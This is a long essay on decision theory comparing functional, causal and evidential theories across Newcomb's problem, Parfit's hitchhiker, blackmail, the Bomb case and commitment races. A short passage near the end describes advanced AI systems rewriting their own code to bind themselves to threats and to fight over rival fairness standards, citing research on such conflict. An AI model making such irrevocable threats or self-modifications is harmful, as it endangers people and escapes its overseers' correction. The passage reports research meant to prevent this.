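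Many people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to defend a less popular verdict in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to take only B on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would take both boxes if B were empty. Then a policy of taking only B when both are full is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010, while a policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. A functional agent who sees both boxes full therefore takes only B, even though the $1,000 in A is visible. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the rational choice is to take both, since that guarantees $1,000 more.

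Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two choices as equivalent because in each the agent gives up $1,000 that nobody can now take from her, and someone predicted whether she would. They suspect that people judge the cases differently because the hitchhiker would be betraying someone who saved her life. That may be so, but this explanation supports the causal theorist at least as well. If paying seems right because of gratitude or duty, that intuition doesn't support the view that paying serves the hitchhiker's own ends.

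### Whether such agents need to bind themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow functional decision theory don't need to bind themselves, because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act. Binding takes foresight and may cost money, and an agent can't prepare separately for every problem she might meet. A hitchhiker who follows the theory needs no contract or hypnotist, because the driver can see that she will pay and so lets her in.

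One argument for functional decision theory is that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Parfit would reject this, since he thinks it can be rational to make oneself do something irrational. But functional theory does not depend on this argument. Gauthier needs the principle that if a disposition is rational, so is acting on it, whereas a functional agent pays because paying has the highest expected utility as her theory calculates it. Parfit's disagreement with her is therefore about how to calculate expected utility. Schmied would describe her as cooperating with her past self.

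The theory also applies to some of the everyday cases that interested Schelling. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a person who values being fit at $1,000,000 and needs a few dozen trips to the gym to become fit, but gains $1,000 worth of comfort each time she skips one. A causal agent who thinks today's trip will not affect later ones stays at home every time. A functional agent notices that she will face the same decision next week. If nothing relevant differs, her procedure will give the same output each time, so she goes. In real life, something usually differs. She may be more tired today than she expects to be next week, but a procedure that lets her skip the gym when she is tired will give her a comfortable evening now and also let her skip nearly every week.

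The woman who banned baseball after lazy mornings has finished her exercise programme, so keeping the rule tonight can't help her exercise. Functional theory may still favour keeping the television off. The rule got her out of bed because she expected to keep it. If that expectation depended on what her decision procedure would output on an evening like this, then a procedure that outputs "watch" would have made her miss weeks of exercise. If she would have expected to keep the rule whatever that output was, she may as well watch the game.

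Functional agents can do without binding only if other people respond to the decision procedure itself. Suppose the driver in the desert reads people's character with only 60% accuracy but trusts any signed contract. A contract costs $5,000 to draw up and makes payment certain. Without one, the functional agent can expect 0.6 × $999,000 = $599,400. With one, the agent gets $1,000,000 − $1,000 − $5,000 = $994,000, so both functional and causal agents should sign. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept this, since they say they would endorse self-binding wherever it produced more utility.

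### The robber and the drug

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss neither Parfit's robber nor Kavka's toxin, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions. In the robber case, functional decision theory's verdict depends on what the robber can detect.

Suppose the robber cannot judge a sane man's character and reacts only to visible signs of the drug. In the earlier illustrative figures, taking the drug has an expected utility of −250 and handing over the gold has one of −2,100. If refusing while sober carries a 60% risk of losing the family, its expected utility is −6,000. The father's decision procedure affects this robber only through what the father visibly does. Yudkowsky and Soares show that causal and functional theory agree whenever the agent's act is connected to other events only by causing them, so both recommend taking the drug.

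The case is different if the robber can read the father's policy. Suppose that after making his threat, the robber can tell with 99% accuracy whether the father would hold out even if the shooting began. If the robber sees that the father would, he leaves, and the remaining risk to the family is 1%. If he misreads the father, the risk is 60%. A father whose policy is to refuse then faces a total risk of 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60% = 1.59%, which is an expected utility of −159. He does better than he would with the drug, and he keeps his manuscripts.

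A father who follows causal decision theory cannot protect himself in this way. The robber can see that the father would open the safe once the first child had been shot, even if he announces that he never will, so the father needs the drug to change what he will do.

Refusing is only narrowly better than taking the drug, even with such a perceptive robber. If he were right less than about 97.5% of the time, the drug would be better, and at 90% refusing would be worth only −690. The 1% risk may also be too low, because a sane father can still give the police the robber's number plate. And if the robber could read people before he broke in, having the drug in the cupboard would also protect a father who follows causal decision theory, since the robber would foresee him taking it.

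Once the father has taken the drug, it is unclear whether what he does is an output of his decision procedure at all. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the decision function as the only cause of an act. On that model, burning the manuscripts must be an output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows for acts that bypass the procedure, in a case where a woman is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. She may have a brain lesion, which 20% of people have and which would make her miss. Missing is worth −30 and hitting is worth 10. In one version, there is a probability *y* that hard-wiring settles whether she shoots, whatever her procedure recommends. Her procedure makes a difference only in the remaining cases, so the expected gain from recommending that she shoot is

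$$(1-y)\,\big(0.2 \times (-30) + 0.8 \times 10\big) = 2(1-y)$$

She does not deliberate about the acts that come from hard-wiring. The drugged father may be like someone for whom *y* is nearly 1. If so, functional theory does not treat the burning as a choice, and the lost manuscripts are simply one of the drug's harms.

If the man's decision procedure still controls what he does, functional decision theory recommends that he not burn them. In Parfit's revised story, burning them lowers his expected utility by 50, and the robber acts the same way whatever the procedure outputs. Functional decision theory would recommend burning them only if the robber's retreat depended on predicting that the man would do so.

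So functional theory does not support Gauthier's view that burning the manuscripts is rational. A policy-selection theorist compares policies made up of the agent's own choices, and drinking and then sparing the manuscripts is a better policy than drinking and then burning them. If the drug makes the better policy impossible, it does so by taking away the father's choice. This is close to Parfit's position, but Parfit calls the burning irrational, while a functional theorist may say that the father did not decide to do it.

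### The toxin

Under this definition, drinking is the better policy in Kavka's puzzle if the scanner's midnight reading depends on what the woman's procedure will output the next afternoon. With the earlier figures, a policy of drinking is then worth 900,000 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Drinking can be the better policy even if the reading depends only imperfectly on her procedure. Suppose she is certain to win if her procedure outputs "drink", and wins with probability *k* if it outputs "refuse". Refusing is then worth *k* × 1,000,000, so drinking is better as long as *k* is below 90%.

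But the scanner detects an intention, not a future act. Kavka mentions that past winners drank less often than past losers, so some people presumably intended to drink and later changed their minds. If the woman is like them, *k* could be high. She might intend to drink because she misjudges what she will do tomorrow, and her procedure's real output would then make little difference to what the scanner detects. In that case functional theory, like causal theory, favours pouring the toxin away. It favours drinking most clearly for someone who knows how she makes decisions, since her intention at midnight will depend on a correct forecast of what she will do in the afternoon.

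Functional theory also shares with Gauthier's the unwelcome result that such a person should drink even though the million is already in her account, and even if the illness is as bad as losing $999,000.

### What would follow if the procedure gave a different output

The main technical objection to functional theory is that it requires agents to reason about something logically impossible. A fixed procedure cannot give two different outputs for the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot have two different sums. If the hitchhiker's procedure outputs "pay" when she reaches town, there is no possible world in which it outputs "refuse" for that input. Yet she must work out what would have happened if it had.

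A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible, and philosophers disagree about which ones are true. On the standard view, which tests conditionals by looking at possible worlds, all counterpossibles are true, because no possible world makes the "if" clause true and the rest false. Both "If my procedure had output 'refuse', the driver would have left me" and "If my procedure had output 'refuse', the driver would have saved me" would then be true, so the hitchhiker could not use either to decide.

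Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal theory, is that it lacks a satisfactory account of subjunctive dependence. Pearl explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Their formula therefore works only for an agent who already has the right graph. Dai's version has the same gap, since he doesn't say how the agent's mathematical intuition should assign probabilities.

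The hitchhiker might try to avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if she used a different procedure, since she could have had one. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this does not help because the driver examined the procedure she actually has. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the driver's prediction changing as though her actual procedure had behaved like the other one, which is the problem she was trying to avoid.

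*Cheating Death in Damascus* admits that functional theory also needs an account of how similar two procedures must be to count as giving the same output. Suppose the driver relies on a twitch in the hitchhiker's face. If the hitchhiker twitches because she expects to refuse, the driver's judgement depends on her procedure, and she should pay. If the twitch is an inherited habit that happens to be common among people who refuse, it does not depend on her procedure, just as blue eyes would not, and she should keep her money. The driver could be 99% accurate in either case, so the driver's accuracy alone does not determine what a functional agent should do.

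Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably impossible. A functional agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, mostly about how people would have predicted her, and humans already answer these fairly well. This shows that people can reason in some such cases, but a mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is true. A hitchhiker with her hand on her wallet is almost certain what her decision procedure outputs and must still reason as if it output something else.

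They also argue that causal theory has a similar problem. If the world is deterministic, a causal agent can take only one act, so she too imagines doing things that she will not and cannot do. They say that any argument that functional agents do not control the output of their procedure would equally show that causal agents do not control their acts. This is a fair reply to someone who objects to all impossible suppositions. Causal theory is still better specified, however, because causal theorists have detailed accounts of what to hold fixed when they imagine a different act.

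Two papers from 2026 bear on the problem, but neither solves it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* argues that decision theorists often use causal diagrams informally and draw stronger conclusions than the diagrams can support. It replaces them with equations that state how each variable depends on others and on unexplained factors. To compare theories, it considers what would happen if everyone in a population were made to follow a given one, perhaps through education. This change is possible, since people could follow a different theory, but comparing theories this way does not tell a functional agent what would follow if her existing procedure gave a different output.

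*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes computer programs that learn from experience and choose whole policies. At each step, a program calculates the reward it can expect from each candidate policy in the worst environment it has not ruled out. It then selects the best policy and draws an action from it. In Newcomb-like problems, the program's model of the environment can depend directly on the policy, so the model already specifies what would happen under each one. This shows that a machine with a suitable model can choose policies without a general theory of counterpossibles. The hitchhiker still has to find out whether her driver bases his prediction on her decision procedure or on her facial expression.

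### Fisher's disposition-based theory

Returning to dispositions would avoid impossible suppositions, because an agent could have had a different disposition. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher identifies problems in Gauthier's version of this approach and develops one he thinks is easier to defend. He assesses dispositions from a critical point that, in Newcomb's problem, comes before the agent visits the predictor. Being disposed at that point to take one box leads the predictor to fill it.

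The theory therefore has to specify when the critical point occurs. Yudkowsky objected that the critical point would come too late if the predictor had worked from a record of the universe made before the agent was born. A defender can answer that Fisher's critical point comes before the prediction in any such case. Functional decision theory doesn't need to specify such a time, because its agent takes one box whenever the prediction depends on what her procedure outputs, even if the prediction was made before her birth.

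Fisher does not think intuitions about cases give us a strong reason to prefer either his theory or causal decision theory. He argues that his theory better suits the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality, so his argument depends heavily on what those purposes are. If people call acts rational partly to encourage habits that benefit everyone, they have a reason to call paying the driver rational. But if they mainly want to advise someone who is already in town and deciding what to do with her money, the case for the causal answer, not paying, is stronger.

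## Blackmail and the Bomb case: accepting a known loss

A hitchhiker who pays her driver has at least got home alive, but policy-selection theories can also require an agent to accept a loss she foresees when, as far as she can tell, her policy has gained her nothing. Two such cases, one about blackmail and one about a bomb, divide supporters of functional decision theory from its critics more sharply than Newcomb's problem does.

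### The blackmail letter

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that, if run, will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once started, the program stops only if the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer wants the money but does not want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The target has just received a letter saying the program is running. Should the target pay?

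Causal and evidential agents both pay, because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends them letters. Before she made her prediction, both agents would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

A functional agent refuses. She imagines that if her decision procedure outputs "pay" for someone who has received the letter, she will receive it and lose $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she imagines that the blackmailer foresaw this and never ran the program, which leaves her $1,000 better off. Since the blackmailer never makes mistakes, she will not in fact receive a letter, so she loses nothing by being ready to refuse.

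Her refusal matters because it prevents the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with a letter about termites. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her in only two cases: the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it is true and she won't. An evidential agent pays, because paying would be evidence that her house has no termites. Causal and functional agents both refuse, because whether she has termites does not depend on what she would do. If the chance of termites is 1%, a policy of paying costs her 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average and does not make termites any less likely.

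### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Functional decision theory's verdict changes quickly once the blackmailer can make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that someone will pay. A person who would refuse then receives a letter 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 a person who would pay loses every time. They say the agent should pay if the chance of error is 0.011%. That looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110 on average.

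Their blackmailer errs in only one direction. If she instead made both kinds of mistake at the same rate *e*, someone who would refuse to pay would receive a letter with probability *e* and lose 1,000,000*e* on average, while someone who would pay would receive one with probability 1 − *e* and lose 1,000(1 − *e*) on average. Refusing is then the better policy only if *e* is below 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1%.

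| Error rate | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 | $999.90 | Refuse |
| 0.05% | $500 | $999.50 | Refuse |
| 0.2% | $2,000 | $998 | Pay |
| 1% | $10,000 | $990 | Pay |

One-boxing is the better policy in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time, but refusing blackmail is better only if the blackmailer predicts the victim's response correctly more than 99.9% of the time. The threshold is so high because each mistake costs the refuser a thousand times what the blackmailer demands. A functional agent should therefore give in to most realistic blackmailers who demand little and threaten a large loss. If the blackmailer is wrong 1% of the time, the agent should pay any demand up to about $10,100.

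*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* notes that the functional agent's substitute for a public commitment works better the more accurate the predictor is. A real commitment would work much better than this substitute against the 1% blackmailer, as it would with a driver who reads character badly. If the blackmailer could not misread a signed and published contract to refuse, the contract would save the agent the $990 she can otherwise expect to lose.

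### After the letter has arrived

In Schwarz's blackmail case, an indiscretion would ruin you if it became public, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so even someone who follows functional theory might receive the threat. You are also certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He doesn't see how it matters that people who refuse seldom receive such threats, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

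If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, functional theory recommends refusing to pay the $1 only when the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. Needing such accuracy makes the case less realistic, but it doesn't answer the objection, since Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer that accurate.

He also objects, on more technical grounds, that the functional agent evaluates refusing by considering a situation in which no letter comes, so she has nothing to refuse. In any situation where she refuses, she has received the letter. Functional theory therefore can't simply be causal theory with an unusual view of what would happen if she refused.

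Defenders of functional theory reply that refusers seldom receive a letter. Suppose the blackmailer has an error rate of 0.05% and considers a million people who would refuse and a million who would pay. About 500 refusers receive letters and lose $500 million in total, while about 999,500 payers receive letters and lose $999.5 million in total. Anyone choosing which group to join without knowing whether a letter will come should therefore join the refusers.

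But the 500 refusers who have received letters are no longer in that position. Each can work out that the blackmailer has misjudged her, and each would save $999,000 by paying now. A defender can reply that she could not have been a refuser with an exception for mistakes, because every letter that reaches a refuser is a mistake, so the exception would make her someone who pays. This is a good answer to someone designing a policy. Schwarz can accept all of it and still say that the woman holding the letter has a different problem, which is how to avoid losing a million dollars by tomorrow.

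Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their agent refuses to pay even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly. They also deny that she would want to follow causal theory just long enough to pay, since a procedure that did this would attract blackmailers. Parfit's father is glad to have a drug that makes him act against his aims for a while, whereas this agent would turn down a drug that made her do what a causal theorist thinks would serve hers.

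A letter can also be sent by mistake because a computer fault starts the program. If the letter truthfully reports the fault, no prediction of the agent's choice led to the threat. Her procedure's answer to such a letter does not affect whether one arrives, so under functional theory she should pay. But she would need to be sure that the blackmailer could not fake the report, because a policy of paying after faults would give blackmailers a reason to fake them.

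Schwarz agrees that being known to refuse helps, but he would get this benefit by changing what the agent wants. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald is too proud to submit and would rather bring Stormy down with him, refusing is his best act under causal theory, and Stormy will leave him alone. To refuse the $1,000 demand in the earlier case, a causal agent would have to value her defiance at more than $999,000. Like MacIntosh's leader who comes to want retaliation, she would then be serving her own aims even when the threat was made by mistake, whereas a functional agent who refuses such a threat serves none of hers.

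Schwarz calls functional decision theory's verdict insane but concedes that this isn't much of an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that paying the $1 is irrational. Schwarz doubts that either side could prove its view from premises the other accepts.

### Tom, Joe and the pill

In *Desirable dispositions and rational actions*, the philosopher Richard Chappell makes the same point with a version of Parfit's fatal threat case. Tom, like the woman on Parfit's island, visibly carries out every threat he makes. He straps on a bomb and forces his neighbour Joe to shine his shoes. Joe then takes a pill that visibly disposes him to ignore all threats, and Tom leaves him alone until, because of a mental glitch, he threatens Joe again. Joe ignores him, and Tom sets off the bomb.

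Chappell thinks that Joe was sensible to take the pill and foolish to ignore the last threat. He is arguing against Yudkowsky's principle that a rational person never envies someone else's mere choices. Yudkowsky says that in Newcomb's problem, a woman who takes both boxes envies the choice of a woman who took one. Chappell replies that she envies only the other woman's disposition. She wishes she had had it when the predictor examined her, and had then unexpectedly taken both boxes.

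One reader objected that Joe does not need to be irrational; he only needs Tom to believe that he is. Once Tom believes this, he stops making threats, and Joe's plan to ignore them is a good response to Tom's behavior. But this gives Joe no reason to carry out the plan if Tom threatens him anyway.

Another reader replied that Chappell had described a failure that doesn't matter, because updateless decision theory and its relatives are meant for situations where outcomes depend on what people would do, regardless of why. That is a fair answer to another of Chappell's examples, a demon who tortures anyone whose mental capacities reach a minimal standard of rationality, but it does not help with Tom, who cares only about whether Joe would give in.

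A policy-selection theorist has two better answers. First, taking the pill may have been a mistake. If shining shoes costs Joe $20 a day and his life is worth $10,000,000 to him, ignoring every threat is the better policy only if Tom has a glitch on fewer than one day in 500,000, or about once in 1,400 years. A more ordinary Tom would have glitches more often than that, in which case Joe should not have taken the pill. Second, Joe could have chosen a disposition to ignore threats except during Tom's glitches. If Joe can recognize a glitch, and Tom can't deliberately have or fake one, giving in during glitches won't bring on more threats, so the best policy is to shine the shoes when one occurs.

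These answers save Joe without adopting Chappell's view, but only because Joe's story doesn't rule them out. If the demands are heavy enough, the slips are rare enough, and Joe can't tell a slip from an ordinary threat, then under the best policy he still ignores the threat and dies.

### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which someone must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes Left will set it off and burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100.

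You must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she left it empty. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and have a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

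Causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking Right and paying the $100, while functional decision theory recommends taking Left. If your procedure output "Left" in this situation, the simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and you would have found an empty box and saved your money.

Suppose your life is worth $10,000,000 to you. A policy of taking Right when you see a bomb costs $100. A policy of taking Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing you, which is an expected loss of far less than a cent. Left would still be the better policy even if the predictor failed once in 200,000 times, since the expected loss would then be $50. The odds in the story are so extreme that a policy theorist can hardly say the risk of death is too high.

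The functional verdict depends on what the simulated person saw, which MacAskill leaves open. If the simulated person also saw a bomb in Left, your policy for people who see bombs determines the prediction, and the calculation above is right. But if the simulated person saw an empty box, only your policy for empty boxes affects the prediction, so you could take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor would then leave Left empty unless she made a mistake, in which case you would lose $100 instead of your life. On that reading, functional theory agrees with the other theories that you should take Right when you see a bomb, so the case separates them only if the simulated person saw one too.

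She may then have had the same experiences you are having now, so you might wonder whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking Left would save the real person $100. But with the same figures, a causal agent who cared about the real person's money and not about what happened to a simulation would have to be more than 99.999% sure of being the simulation before taking Left. In any case, MacAskill can stipulate that you know you are not the simulation.

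### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill thinks that functional theory violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle that he thinks should constrain any plausible decision theory. On this principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and of the utility of each act should choose the act that gives her the most utility. She does not need to calculate expected utility, since there is nothing to average over. Someone looking at the bomb knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100.

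A Bayesian might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything they learn by observation. MacAskill replies that, on one common view, people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence. He adds that similar principles could cover agents who are only nearly certain.

The principle rules out much more than taking Left. Parfit's hitchhiker is also certain of her situation once she reaches town, and she would be $1,000 richer if she kept her money. The same is true of a woman who can see a million dollars in one of Newcomb's boxes and $1,000 in the other, since she would gain $1,000 by taking both. Unless they care about something besides the money, the principle implies that the hitchhiker should not pay and that the woman should take both boxes. Anyone who accepts functional theory because of such cases has already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs.

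*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the dispute more neutrally. All the theories calculate the expected utility of following a decision rule, but only some condition on what the agent now observes. Guaranteed Payoffs in effect requires the agent to do so. The paper also treats functional theory as a combination of two ideas, not conditioning on the current observation and using an unusual notion of causality.

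Someone could accept the second idea without the first. She would take one box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where she can't see what the predictor did. She would take Right when she saw the bomb and pay the blackmailer once the letter came. This compromise seems attractive, but she would also not pay the driver in the hitchhiker case, so she would again need a way to bind herself.

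### Why each side finds the other absurd

Defenders of taking Left point out that among a trillion trillion people who would take Left, only about one finds a bomb there and has to burn. The others take an empty box and keep their $100, whereas people who would take Right nearly all lose it. Policy theorists think a critic who looks only at the person facing the bomb is judging the policy by a single rare outcome.

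MacAskill's critic deliberately chose an agent who knows that the predictor was wrong about her. Nobody else exists, so no one will gain from her death, and the people who would have kept their $100 are only hypothetical. She gives up a happy life because her policy would have done well if the predictor had been right.

The policy theorist finds it just as strange to decide from the observation alone. If the agent is disposed to take Right whenever she sees a bomb, that disposition leads the predictor to put one there. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about similar cases, though they admit that their conclusions look odd.

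Both calculations are correct answers to different questions. The functional theorist's difficulty is that she offers hers as advice to the woman looking at the bomb. Someone designing agents can ignore the rare one who burns. But this woman's policy, though a good bet, has already lost, so advice to her seems to need a reason she could care about now.

MacAskill also argues that the advice depends on facts that either don't exist or shouldn't matter so much. He describes two calculators that are identical except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. The second might be giving the negative of the right answer, or it might come from a country where a minus sign marks a positive number, in which case both calculators do the same sum in different notations. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm the second one is running. If he is right,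 there may be no fact about whether the predictor's simulation ran the agent's algorithm, and so no fact about whether she should burn under functional theory.

He adds that a small change in how the predictor works can reverse the theory's verdict. If the predictor had relied on a statistical tendency, such as Scots choosing differently from the English, functional theory would ignore the correlation, as it does when Newcomb's predictor uses eye colour, and recommend taking Right. A series of small steps leads from this crude predictor to one who runs a full simulation, and at some point in the series the theory would switch from recommending Right, which costs $100, to recommending Left, which means burning to death.

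Functional theory is less dangerous to follow if the agent is unsure how the predictor worked. Suppose that, before seeing the boxes, she thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that the predictor plants the bomb whatever anyone would choose. A policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about $1,000, ten times the price of Right. So even under functional theory, a real person who found such a bomb should almost certainly pay the $100. But MacAskill's agent has no such doubts, so under the theory she should still take Left.

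### When the threatener chooses a policy too

So far, refusal has been useful because the threateners react to their targets. But a blackmailer can also choose a policy. Suppose she sets her program to run against every target, whatever she predicts. The letter then no longer depends on the target's decision procedure, and a functional agent should pay, since refusing would cost the agent $1,000,000 every time. If instead the target's refusal is already settled and the blackmailer knows it, she should leave the target alone to avoid incriminating herself. Each therefore wants the other to be the one who adapts.

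If many people refuse, this can also change what the blackmailer does. With an error rate of 1%, she mistakenly sends letters to 1% of refusers and loses $1,000,000 each time, so she makes a profit only if more than about 91% of her potential targets would pay. A single target should pay such a blackmailer, as the earlier table shows. But if a tenth of all targets follow the same functional procedure, and the blackmailer knows what it outputs, refusing would make blackmail unprofitable and she would stop, so the procedure should output "refuse".

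*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies players who can bind themselves irrevocably, with commitments that may depend on the commitments of others. Its opening example is a letter in which Britain orders retaliation that would be pointless by the time it was carried out. The letter can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and can respond to it. The paper observes that whoever commits first has a clear advantage, and that the commitments settle everything, leaving the players no further choices.

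Commitment causes trouble when both sides commit before either has seen what the other did. Suppose two people can share 10 units if their demands are compatible and otherwise get nothing. Each can commit to demanding 8 or wait to see what the other does. The figures are illustrative, with the first person's share given first.

| | Second person commits to 8 | Second person waits |
|---|---|---|
| First person commits to 8 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
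| First person waits | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

Let *p* be the first person's probability that the other will commit. Committing gives her an expected 8(1 − *p*), and waiting gives her 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Committing is better if *p* is below 60%. If each thinks the other is 30% likely to commit, each expects 5.6 from committing and 4.1 from waiting, so both commit and get nothing.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how agents can get into this position. He calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose only by expected consequences and do not care whether someone's past malice produced their current options. They threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters enough. In Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, such an agent wins by being the first to throw her steering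 wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

In Kokotajlo's account, whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much she has learned about her opponent's commitments when she makes her own, rather than on clock time. If she thinks carefully about her opponent, she may discover that the opponent has already committed, and then find it best to submit. This gives her a reason to commit before thinking. Both sides would do better if they both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may make commitments that they would have recognized as foolish after an hour's thought.

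Binding oneself to fight can still be dangerous when the intentions are good. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that resolve to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of a fair demand. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they are dividing 10 hectares and one system can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each system 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives that system about 3.3 and the other about 6.7. If each has adopted the solution that favours it and has bound itself to fight anyone who offers less, no division will satisfy both.

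Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a serious problem. People rarely make threats of this kind today, but he thinks AI systems might be able to bind themselves much more easily, because they could alter their own code. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have ended if she could have committed herself to it.

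### Why updateless choice does not end the race

An updateless agent can get caught in such races too, even though she needs no device to bind herself. She already follows the policy that looked best from her earliest beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong about her opponent. If she began by thinking that her opponent was only 30% likely to commit, the best policy in the table is to demand 8 whatever she later learns. She sticks to that demand even when she finds that her opponent reasoned in the same way. A causal agent who had not yet bound herself would see the other's commitment, accept 2, and avoid the fight.

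An agent who adapts to what she learns has the opposite weakness. If her opponent knows that she will yield to a demand of 8, he has good reason to make it. Learning more helps her avoid a fight, but it also lets others influence her by controlling what there is to learn. She can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, because others can also influence that decision if it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't, she may as well not have learned it. She has to choose how updateless to be using whatever beliefs she has at the time.

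Some policies do better than always accepting or always refusing. Faced with a demand of 8, an agent could accept with a probability of 60% and otherwise refuse. The person making the demand would then expect 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, less than the 5 he could have had by waiting. An opponent who knows about this policy therefore gains nothing by bullying her, and if he does so anyway, she refuses only 40% of the time. However, the policy deters him only if he expected it when he made his commitment. If he thought she always yields, they may still both end up with nothing.

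### Limiting the damage

Recent proposals aim to reduce the harm from failed bargaining without requiring the two sides to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agenda comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

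The oldest example is the surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. A potential victim gives herself a new aim so that people will threaten that instead of what she really values. For example, the blackmailer's target might make herself care as much about the destruction of a worthless token as about losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer would rather threaten the token, since she can destroy it without incriminating herself. If the target is as likely to pay as before, the blackmailer gets as much money. But if the blackmailer misjudges a target who refuses to pay, and carries out the threat, the target loses only the token.

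Surrogate goals therefore do not protect anyone from extortion. They also work only if the victim resists or gives in as she would have to the original threat. If she cares less about the token, the blackmailer will go back to threatening her reputation.

The two sides also have to trust each other's commitments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify only afterwards. For some cases they find efficient ways to tell whether such an improvement exists, and for others they prove that the question is computationally hard. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might rule out these improvements by making incompatible commitments too early. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center reports that it has begun testing whether current models will make such commitments, though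 it has few people working on this.

Another approach is to add a clause that applies only if bargaining fails. In the game above, the two people could agree that if both demand 8, each will take 2 and leave the rest, instead of fighting and getting nothing. Whatever demands they have already settled on, neither is worse off with the clause, and both are better off if their demands clash.

But the clause may change what they demand. Committing to 8 is now worth 8(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which is more than waiting is worth unless the other person is certain to commit. Without the clause, anyone who thought the other more than 60% likely to commit had a reason to wait. With it, both will demand 8 and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by waiting. Each should therefore accept the clause only if she has good reason to think it will not lead the other to demand more.

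## Does doing better show that a theory is right?

People who accept that an agent should take the box with the bomb in it usually do so because agents with such policies seem to do better overall. Their argument can be put as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker case and others like them, agents who follow a policy-selection theory end up better off than agents who follow causal decision theory.
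2. We should judge a theory of rational choice by how well its followers fare.
3. So the policy-selection theory's verdicts are correct, including its verdicts on costly acts.

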